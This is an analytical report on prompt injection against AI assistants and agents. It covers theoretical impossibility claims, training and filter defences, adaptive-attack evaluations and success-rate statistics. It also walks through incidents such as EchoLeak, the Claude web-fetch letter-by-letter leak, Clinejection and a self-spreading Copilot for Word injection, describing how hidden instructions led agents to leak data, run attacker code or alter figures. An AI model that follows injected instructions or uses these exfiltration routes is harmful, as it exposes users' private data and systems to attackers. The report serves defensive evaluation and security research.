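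The formula is a standard result and is correct, but the theorem built on it is weaker than its title suggests, partly because the authors assume the overlap that matters most. They prove that overlap exists when text first enters the model, because a word like "the" gets the same representation wherever it appears. But the model makes its decisions in later layers, where representations also reflect context, including labels, and there the authors explicitly assume the overlap. To support this assumption, they compared system prompts with user messages inside one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the two were most distinct in the early-middle layers and less so near the output. This comparison used a different measure of distance, which can't be put into the formula, and it doesn't establish that the distributions overlap. The assumption remains unproven, but it is plausible given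 how easily style misled the models that Ye and colleagues tested.

The security property is also stricter than resisting injection. Pant and colleagues require a model to have exactly the same probabilities of refusing, using a tool or saving something to memory for any two untrusted texts with the same meaning. Suppose the mail assistant refuses a hidden order every time in English and 99.9% of the time in Portuguese, and asks the user what to do in the remaining cases. This assistant violates the property even though it never obeys the attacker. An assistant that obeyed every hidden order in every language would satisfy it.

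The proof also has a gap. The finite-training step shows that good behaviour on the training examples does not guarantee good behaviour on all others. But the main theorem is that the property fails on some other example, which does not follow. A calculator that gets a few thousand sums right may still get one wrong, but it need not. The argument supports only the weaker claim that training alone cannot provide a guarantee. The authors' own experiment fits this reading. They tried five injection techniques on two small models, and both models refused every time. The attacks changed only things like the length and tone of the replies, which the authors admit does not strictly violate their property.

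Finally, the theorem exempts systems with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, systems with hard attention masks that keep untrusted text out of the computations that make decisions, and systems in which an external policy engine determines what the model may do. So even if the proof were sound, it would not show that every AI system must remain vulnerable to injection.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026), an earlier and even narrower impossibility result, concerns wrappers, which alter a prompt before it reaches the model. It proves that a wrapper cannot remove every unsafe prompt if it leaves all safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, meaning that small changes in the prompt produce only small changes in the wrapper's output. Such a wrapper must let through at least one prompt exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. The proof does not cover changes to the model itself.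 It also seems not to apply to a filter that blocks suspicious text, because blocking is not continuous, though such a filter can still make mistakes.

### Building the separation into the model

Researchers have tried to train models to separate instructions from data. StruQ, short for "structured queries", borrows from the remedy for SQL injection. As *ResumeShield* (2026) describes it, the method reserves certain delimiter tokens for the system's designer and fine-tunes the model to follow instructions only from the part those tokens mark as the prompt. Reserving the tokens stops an attacker from forging the delimiters, but the model still has to learn to respect them. Narisetty and colleagues report that attacks designed with knowledge of StruQ have succeeded in most trials.

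*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes how a model represents text. A model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a token normally has the same embedding wherever it appears. ASIDE takes these numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees if the token belongs to the data, so a pair (3, 1) in an instruction becomes (−1, 3) in an email. The application decides which text to rotate, and nothing an attacker writes can undo the rotation. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary tasks, with no attacks in the training data.

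Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than in similar models that used only labels and written explanations, and usefulness barely changed. On one set of indirect injections, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a harder set it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, but the results varied widely by model. The rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B, but only from 43.3% to 41.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers gave injected text the embeddings of instructions instead of data, the models followed it almost twice as often, which shows that the rotation itself provided part of the protection.

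Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as the kind of separation their theorem calls for, but its results show that distinguishing instructions from data internally is not enough to stop injections. In a Llama model with ASIDE, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer, so the guesser in the theorem would make no errors there, yet the model still followed many injections. Even in the ordinary version of the model, a classifier could separate the two fairly reliably after several layers. Models may therefore fail more because they have not learned to use information about the source consistently than because they lack it. This is more hopeful than the theorem, since training can change how a model uses information it already has.

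The evidence for ASIDE is still limited. The team tested models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on single exchanges, using fixed sets of attacks. An agent that works through many steps and receives tool results between them would be harder to protect. Hermon and colleagues included ASIDE among their 48 configurations, none of which achieved both high security and high fidelity. As *ResumeShield* notes, developers who use another company's hosted model can't alter its internals, so most businesses would have to wait for their suppliers to adopt such a design.

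### "Not perfectly" and "not well enough"

Companies trust people with work even though people also fall for tricks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get one, so the employer uses software to cap the amount a worker can refund. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist such manipulation better than a person would, but says using one may not always be feasible or affordable.

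The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to online scams misleading, because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI has a duty to fix. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't refute the comparison. If an agent made fewer serious mistakes than a careful employee, the technical origin of those mistakes would be a weak reason to reject it. Scale is a stronger reason to doubt the comparison. A trick that works on one employee may not work on the next, but millions of people can use copies of the same model, and an attacker can test a trick in private before using it on the other copies.

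The arguments for impossibility concern only perfect protection, which locks and spam filters don't offer either. Whether a model is good enough depends on how often it fails, how often attackers try and how much harm a failure does. If each attempt on the mail assistant had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance, the attacker's overall chance would be about 0.01%. Although neither assistant is perfect, a company might reasonably use the one that fails less often for work that it would never give the other.

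Hermon and colleagues add that the right balance depends on the task. A translation service has to keep every sentence, including those that look like orders, and little harm is done if the model occasionally answers one. An agent that can move money should discard a suspicious sentence rather than obey it. A framework that required the same level of resistance from every system would therefore not suit both.

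### When the user wants the instructions followed

The discussion so far has treated an email as data, which is correct if the user only wants a summary. But if the user asks the mail assistant to deal with whatever the accountant needs, the accountant's email contains instructions that the assistant should follow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that much of what agents do is like this, because agents work with other people's requests, stored notes and files that explain how to perform a task. A model that never acted on outside text would be safe from injection but of little use for such work.

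One of their examples contains no hidden order. An email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should go ahead if that is true, but the email is an attack if it is false. The words are the same either way, so perfectly separating instructions from data would not help.

The researchers tested this with pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In one version the clause was a claim of authority, such as a statement that company policy already allowed the assistant to send a confirmation. In the other it was neutral. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should have sent nothing. A standard Llama model replied to 54.0% of the emails with a claim of authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. With SecAlign training, the same model's reply rates rose to 88.2% and 85.1%. The researchers suggest that SecAlign taught the model to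 resist the typical wording of attacks, but not to work out what the user had authorised.

The researchers also give an informal impossibility argument. For any action an agent might take, an attacker can invent a context in which the action would be appropriate. If the agent believes such claims, some attacks will succeed. If it rejects them, it will sometimes refuse a legitimate request. An agent faces this dilemma only when it can't check the claim, and a human assistant with only the email would face it too. The mail assistant could look up the refund in the company's expenses system, where a stranger's email can't create an approval. Other claims are harder to check. In another of the researchers' examples, an email asks the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday, and there may be no record that shows whether this is true.

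## How well do trained models and filters withstand determined attackers?

No model yet separates instructions from data perfectly, so a buyer needs to know how often a defence fails. Developers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts (or of attacked scenarios) in which the attacker reaches the goal. Many published rates are close to zero, but how reassuring they are depends on who the attackers were, what they knew and how many times they tried.

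### Defences that act on the model or its inputs

AI companies train their models to put the developer's instructions first and the user's second, and to give no authority to text that arrives through a tool, such as a fetched email. OpenAI checks this with an "instruction hierarchy evaluation", which *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes as a test of whether a model keeps to its system-level instructions when user input or retrieved data conflicts with them. The weak point, as Ye and colleagues found, is that a model may judge where a passage came from more by its style than by its label.

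Marking outside content requires no model training. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe two such defences. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest of the input and tells the model which part to follow. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model does not lose track of it. A company can add both cheaply to a model it rents from a supplier.

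In adversarial fine-tuning, developers collect attacks and train the model to keep doing the user's task despite them. StruQ and SecAlign both work this way. Developers hope that a model trained on a wide enough range of attacks will also resist new ones.

Guardrails leave the model unchanged. Many are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks. Another guardrail, Data Sentinel, prompts a separate model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the email. If the model fails to repeat the word, something in the email has probably changed its task. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the same action appears in both runs, it probably came from the email, so MELON flags it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a guardrail in its "auto mode", where a classifier allows or blocks actions so that the user doesn't have to approve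 each one.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed list of attacks against a defence. It takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but developers know roughly what such lists contain and can train against them. In an adaptive attack, the attacker writes text for the particular defence, sees how the defence responds and revises the text. Nasr and colleagues describe a four-step loop: propose candidate texts, score the results, select the best and update the method for the next round.

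Cryptographers assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power, a principle dating to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Nasr and colleagues want the same standard for language models. They argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can beat it in a day, however well it did against a list of attacks. They point to earlier research on image classifiers, in which variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. In their view, researchers now test language models less rigorously than they tested image classifiers a decade ago.

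### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The team picked the methods that seemed most likely to work against each defence. One method trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for texts that scored well. In another, which the team called a search, a model kept rewriting the most promising texts from earlier rounds, with a budget of 800 queries per scenario. The team also tried an older technique that uses the target's internal calculations to adjust a text token by token, and held a public contest for human attackers. The team checked the successful attacks by hand because an automated attacker can earn a high score without achieving anything, as one of theirs had learned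 to do by repeating the same string many times.

Two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks. Attacks beat RPO 98% of the time and Circuit Breakers 100% of the time. StruQ failed in every case the team tried. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection when working as an agent, let through 2% of attacks in a static test but 96% under the search. The attackers evaded Data Sentinel's trap every time and got the model to do their own task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

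The researchers tested the remaining defences on AgentDojo, a set of everyday tasks for an agent, such as handling messages and travel plans. The table shows results for two of the models they tried to protect. It leaves out the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini, which never succeeded, even without a defence.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
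|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON (second run) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

On Gemini, marking the text made almost no difference to the search for working attacks. PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Protect AI reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks, while PromptGuard had little effect on either. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a good deal of legitimate mail. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.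 Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a broader defence.

The last column doesn't fully fit the paper's headline claim that attacks succeed more than 90% of the time against most defences. GPT-5 Mini resisted the attacks in a quarter of cases with no added defence, and some defences seem to have improved on that. The researchers expect that attacks with a larger budget would beat GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they did not show it. They also warn that the search varies a lot between runs, so the differences between rows in that column may be partly due to chance.

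### What human attackers managed

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and entrants beat all 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but the organisers did not tell them which defence, if any, was in place.

The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. Humans as a group succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the humans, since hundreds of people might work on a scenario while the search was run only once on each. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

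Most individual submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, fewer than 1% succeeded, but every scenario had at least one successful submission. A company could have accurately reported the attackers' success rate as below 1% or as 100%, depending on whether it counted submissions or scenarios.

### Was the test too generous to the attackers?

The search had access to the agent's outputs and even the filters' confidence scores, whereas a stranger who writes to a mail assistant usually cannot see how it reacts. This difference matters more for an in-house system whose setup outsiders don't know than for a product on public sale, where an attacker can open an account and test attacks. But even without any knowledge of the defence, the search succeeded 76% of the time against a Llama model protected by MELON, compared with 95% with full knowledge.

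The attacks also took fairly few queries. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 queries with no defence and only 14 with Spotlighting. The highest typical figure for any combination of model and defence was 110 queries, for GPT-5 Mini with MELON.

The paper leaves out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside text, because the injected text could not have changed the plan in most of the chosen scenarios. Its results therefore apply to defences that depend on a model or classifier recognising an attack. They also apply to 2025 models.

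### Evidence that models have improved

Anthropic's figures for its coding agent are the most striking. The company commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to attack coding agents in 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and so could not have trained on. According to Anthropic's announcement, which Willison quotes, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions lead the agent to run a malicious package.

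Anthropic also reports progress in the models themselves. In June 2026 it wrote that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September, describes tests without the extra safeguards that the company uses in its products. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. But Anthropic warns that in some circumstances the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions.

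OpenAI's published rates are higher, with a clear gap between direct and indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find them. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against the related model Luna. Cross, citing a blog's analysis of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), reports that in October GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%, which means 2.87% and 4.20% succeeded. If OpenAI used the same test both times, Sol improved and Luna got worse.

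These rates come from different tests, so they do not show that Anthropic's models are safer than OpenAI's. A company's rate depends partly on how hard the attacks it chooses are, and an attacker trained to find weaknesses, like GPT-Red, should find more of them than a fixed list of attacks would. The rates are also for earlier models, and a buyer shouldn't assume that they hold for the newer ones both companies have released. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's latest system card, which has a section on prompt injection in agents.

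### How to read zero successes in 720 attempts

A test with no successes does not prove that the success rate is zero. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The probability that all 720 fail is then (1 − p)^720. Statisticians usually take as an upper bound the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.4%

If the true success rate were higher than about 0.4%, 720 failures in a row would have been unlikely. That limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

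However, *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* explains that the Opus 5 result comes from Trajectory Labs running each of its 72 scenarios ten times. If a model that resists a scenario once nearly always resists it again, the nine repeats add little information. The test then has effectively 72 independent results instead of 720, and the same formula gives an upper bound of about 4%. The right bound probably lies between that and the one for 720 results. The test is also much weaker if the attackers repeated the same text ten times than if they studied each failure and revised the text before the next run.

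The same calculation applies to Fernando Irarrázaval's email challenge. Treating each of the roughly 6,000 failed attempts as independent gives a bound of 0.05%, and counting each of the roughly 2,000 participants as one attempt gives 0.15%. But everyone attacked the same assistant, whose instructions forbade it to reveal credentials, run commands or send data out because of anything in an email. An assistant that has to act on some of its emails can't follow such a simple rule.

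Both bounds also assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. When Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini on 80 AgentDojo cases, the fixed attack failed every time, which gives an upper bound of 3.7% on its success rate. That bound was sound for the fixed attack, but the success rate rose to 75% once the attacker could adapt.

New kinds of attack also appear after testers have written their scenarios. In August 2026 Willison described research showing that models were much more likely to follow instructions that had got into their hidden reasoning. The AI companies have since blocked the method the researchers used, but earlier test sets probably didn't include it.

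Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run malicious code in auto mode in most of a handful of trials, though samples of five runs each are too small to show reliably how often the attack would work. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, later acknowledged that this was not strictly prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker. That is correct, so the result does not contradict Trajectory Labs' finding. But the distinction will not matter to a user whose computer has been compromised, and an absence of successful prompt injections does not show that a model is safe to run unattended.

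### What happens when attackers try again

An attacker can easily send more emails, so the success rate for a single attempt can understate the risk. If GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% applied to each attempt on the mail assistant, and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in 24 emails. TechRepublic rightly cautions that OpenAI's percentages describe its test environments and are not the probability of a real breach.

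Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached practically 100% well before the 200th. With safeguards, 57.1% succeeded within 200 attempts.

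The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds 22% of the time in four fifths of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate would be 17.6% on the first attempt and would level off at 80% by 200 attempts, close to what the testers found. The reported percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, which suggests that the test had few scenarios. Repeated attempts therefore succeed quickly against a vulnerable setup but may never succeed against a robust one, and the owner of a mail assistant can't tell from the average which kind they have.

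An attacker who doesn't care whom they hit has better odds than this suggests. If 10,000 companies used similar assistants and 2.87% of single attempts worked, one email to each would produce about 287 successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Correlation would only affect how much the total varies. Some attacks could also spread without further effort from the attacker. Cross reports that OpenAI's red team, which attacks its systems to test them, found injections in simulated environments that made agents copy the attack into email replies, files and Slack posts.

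The unit of measurement matters for the same reason. According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts, the result is excellent. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 56% chance of breaking a given scenario within 200 attempts. Either result would be an improvement on Opus 4.8.

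Results for one use of a model don't carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, without any safeguards, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. A supplier could truthfully quote that 0% attack success rate and still mislead a customer who planned to let the model click through web pages.

### Thousands of copies of one attack

Vendors sometimes support a robustness claim by saying they trained or tested their agent on thousands of successful attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, describes a study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology that gives reason to question how different those attacks were.

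One study ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, in 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded in 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks. At worst, the attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

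The researchers think that once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it on task after task with new wording. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but these only compare wording. RL-Hammer's creators had found that the tool could satisfy its check by changing capital letters. A model trained on a collection of such attacks may learn to resist a few tricks very well but remain vulnerable to the rest.

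The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The final test found 19 hijackings against 11 on only 40 tasks, which the team had chosen because simple attacks already worked on them. A gap of that size could be partly due to chance, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the team tried.

The team also built an alternative called PIPETTE, which rewards the attack tool for discovering new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their texts over about 250 tries broke into at most 10% of the 40 weak spots. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% against 61.86%), so the protection did not come from refusing work. These results are encouraging and agree with Nasr and colleagues' point that training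 image classifiers against attacks helped only when developers kept generating new attacks as the model learned. They still fall well short of a guarantee, and the models were small.

### What a robustness claim can certify

A good test can show that a named version of a product, with particular safeguards switched on, withstood a described set of attacks on a given date. It can also show that a new version does better than the old one on the same attacks, or that a defence doesn't work. Evidence that a defence fails is much more conclusive than evidence that it succeeds. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do for a defence is to "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*". Even that result is weak evidence unless capable attackers knew the defence and tried hard to beat it.

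To interpret a rate, a buyer therefore needs to know how many distinct scenarios it covers, how many attempts the attackers had at each and whether they could adapt. The rate should be reported alongside how much ordinary work the product completed, because a filter that rejected every email would score perfectly. An assessor can check all of this against the test records, but they can't show how the product will perform against a technique that hasn't been invented yet or after the owner connects it to a new tool.

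A success rate also does not measure harm. Even on the most favourable reading, Trajectory Labs' result does not rule out a success rate of 0.4% per attempt. That rate might be acceptable for an assistant that only writes summaries, but not for one that can also send confidential files to outside addresses.

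## When a prompt injection flaw is fixed, what has been fixed?

Vendors often announce that they have fixed a prompt injection flaw, and the announcements are usually true. An attack on a product like the mail assistant has two stages. First the model follows an outsider's text, and then the product lets the model do something harmful, such as sending data to a stranger. Vendors have had much more success blocking the second stage than the first.

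### EchoLeak and the leaks around it

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. In January 2025 the company Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak this material by sending the employee one email. Copilot would leak the material if the employee later asked a question that led it to retrieve that email, even if the employee never clicked on anything.

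*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes, in order, the safeguards that the attack of the same name had to get past. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but the email read like an ordinary request to a colleague. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but missed links written in one alternative format. Such a link could point to an image, which the employee's software would fetch automatically, sending along any secret written into the address. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch pages from anywhere.

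Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips that form of link, and embedded images, from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. The first change blocks one route for the attack. The second keeps Copilot from being deceived by the excluded messages, but also from using them. Neither change makes the model better at recognising instructions from an outsider.

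Only researchers are known to have used EchoLeak, and researchers had found similar leaks before, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call it the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier leak in the same product, reported in February 2024 and fixed that July. It required the user to click a link with private data hidden in it. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* traces image-based leaks back to Bing Chat in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem first, followed by the makers of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

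More Copilot leaks came after EchoLeak. Microsoft patched Reprompt, which needed a single click and, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, did not affect enterprise customers. In May 2026 Willison described a leak in Copilot Cowork, an agent that could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened those messages, images in them could pass data to an attacker. In August Microsoft patched another leak, found by the security company Varonis, that started from a specially written web address, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). These cases show that when EchoLeak became public in June 2025, customers who heard it was fixed learned very little about the next leak. They do not show the same repair failing repeatedly, because several different products share the Copilot name.

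### Approved addresses that anyone can use

The Superhuman leak came from a similar rule about images. Willison explains that the rule approved a Google domain that hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and collect what others submit. One hidden instruction could expose dozens of messages, including financial, legal and medical information. Tightening the rule would stop the leak, but the model would be as easy to fool as before.

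Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had a similar weakness. By default it could contact only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's developer API. Researchers at PromptArmor put their own Anthropic API key in hidden instructions, and the agent uploaded the user's files to their account. An attacker could have taken any file the agent could access. Willison's January 2026 post about the leak doesn't mention a fix. Blocking the domain might break the product, so a better rule would check whose account a request uses.

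A deterministic control can be completely reliable and still permit something it should block. In both products the software enforced its rule correctly, but the rule approved a domain, and strangers can open accounts on both Google Forms and Anthropic's service.

Anthropic's rule for Claude's web-fetching tool was stricter. The ordinary Claude chatbot remembers facts about its users and can open web pages, so a hostile page might contain instructions to add those facts to a web address and visit it. To prevent this, Anthropic let the tool open only addresses that the user had typed, that Claude's search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages the tool had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul used the permission for links by building a site with instructions for Claude to identify its user by following alphabetical links, one letter at a time. He could then read the user's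 name, home city and employer in the site's log.

Each choice among 26 links reveals log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits of information, and ten choices can distinguish about 140 trillion (26¹⁰) strings of letters. Paul's site could collect this information by recording which of the prepared links Claude picked, without Claude ever writing an address of its own.

In July 2026 Willison reported that Anthropic, which told Paul it had already found the problem internally, had closed the hole by removing the exception. Claude might still believe a page that asks it to identify its user, but the tool will no longer follow the page's links. This repair works however the deception is worded, and anyone can check that it works. It also prevents the tool from following useful links on a page it has just opened. Some information may still leak, because a person who owned several of the search results could learn something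 from which one Claude opened, but this would reveal far less than a sequence of letters.

### Cline: removing the model

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up a Claude agent to sort the problem reports that anyone can file on the project's public page. The system pasted each report's title into the agent's instructions, and the agent could run commands. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan explains that an attacker could put an instruction in the title to install a package containing the attacker's code. When he tried this on a copy of the project, Claude followed the instruction every time.

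The agent did not hold the keys for publishing new versions of Cline, but it shared a store of temporary files with the process that published a test version each night. An attacker could plant code in that store, wait for the nightly run and steal the keys, which also worked for the main product. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the flaw to the excessive permissions that Cline had given the agent.

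Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times, but got no useful reply. He remarked that a company advertising compliance with SOC 2, an audited standard for security controls, might be expected to monitor its security inbox. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline acted the same day. It removed the agent, stopped the publishing process from using the shared files and replaced its keys. Removing the agent ended the prompt injection because it left no model in its place to follow injected instructions. The other two repairs would have been good practice even if Cline had never used AI.

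However, Cline deleted the wrong key, then assured Khan on 11 February that none of the old keys worked. Six days later, someone used the key it should have deleted to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. For eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent they had not asked for. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline found no evidence that user data had been exposed.

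Khan could not confirm that whoever stole the key got in through the problem reports, although he considers that the most obvious way. If he is right, the Cline incident was a real attack that began with prompt injection but consisted mostly of older techniques.

### Copilot for Word: no route to close

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found that white text in a Word document could give Copilot instructions when Copilot used the document as source material. In his demonstration, Copilot halved the financial figures in a report and copied the hidden instructions into the new file. Anyone who later used that file as a source could pass the instructions on again. The user did not have to choose the hostile document, because Copilot could find it while searching the user's online storage. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* reports that Copilot has 30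 million paid seats. Måløy showed only that the attack could spread, and did not release it.

Måløy reported the flaw to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that a redesigned editing feature stopped his original wording in early April, but a new wording worked within the week. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5, and Måløy got past the new model the next day. He published on 28 July, 144 days after his report, without revealing his exact text. Microsoft said it had "addressed the findings" and was continuing to strengthen its safeguards, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. But the attack still worked on the day Måløy published.

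The other vendors could block a link, an address or a key. Here the harm is in the document Copilot writes, and Copilot is meant to write documents, so Microsoft tried to stop the deception itself. Both attempts failed when the injection was reworded.

Måløy explains this by saying that a model has to process hostile text to judge it, and by then the text has already influenced the judgement. He thinks a separate filter would have the same problem, because it would need to be about as capable as the model it protects. The argument is persuasive for attacks that look like normal writing, but his demonstration also relied on text that people could not see. Ordinary software could remove text that is too small or too pale to read before Copilot strips the formatting and reads the document. That would block this version of the attack, but someone could still put the instructions in visible text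 deep in a long document, such as on page 60 of an appendix.

Måløy has also suggested that generated documents should carry a record of their sources and the model's edits. This would help a company trace an infection, though it would not prevent one. For now, he advises users to check source documents before using Copilot and to check its work afterwards, which takes up some of the time Copilot is supposed to save.

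### How much is a closed route worth?

These repairs do improve security. The change in July 2026 stopped hostile websites from getting a Claude user's name and employer by a method Paul had demonstrated. An ordinary code review can confirm this kind of repair, whereas no test can confirm that retraining a model has fixed a flaw.

The value of a repair depends on how much it covers. After EchoLeak, Microsoft removed particular forms of link and image. When researchers found a leak through links in Amazon Q, Amazon's assistant for businesses, Amazon stopped displaying links at all, according to *Trust No AI*. Users lose the links, but the change also blocks ways of writing a link that nobody has thought of yet. Lists of safe actions tend to leave gaps. Snowflake's coding agent treated one common command for displaying files as safe to run without approval, and PromptArmor found that an attacker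 could hide a download inside it. Snowflake has fixed that flaw.

An attacker who can already deceive the model needs only one open route. If the mail assistant can leak data through images, links, calendar invitations and replies, closing the first three still leaves replies. A closed ticket is therefore good evidence about the route it names, but little evidence about the product as a whole. A buyer would learn more from a list of every way the product can send data out or change a record. Vendors do not necessarily claim that a fix secures the whole product. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team, says that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

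### What a CVE number records

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public system that gives a number to each disclosed flaw in a particular product, so that vendors, customers and researchers can refer to the same flaw and customers can check for a patch. This works well for a faulty image rule but badly for prompt injection as a whole, because there is no patch for the general weakness.

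*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both records describe a flaw that discloses information over a network and requires no special access or user action. The score also depends on whether an attacker can affect anything beyond the vulnerable component, which is hard to judge for an assistant whose job is to connect other systems. For an easy attack of this type that only discloses information, counting such a wider effect raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6.

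Vulnerability records often omit whether a flaw involved prompt injection. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21521* (2026) shows the entry for a flaw in Copilot for Word, which gives the cause as "improper neutralization of escape, meta, or control sequences", a phrase used for flaws in older kinds of software. The entry lists an official fix and no known exploitation. A reader can't tell from this wording whether the cause was a hidden instruction or an ordinary coding error.

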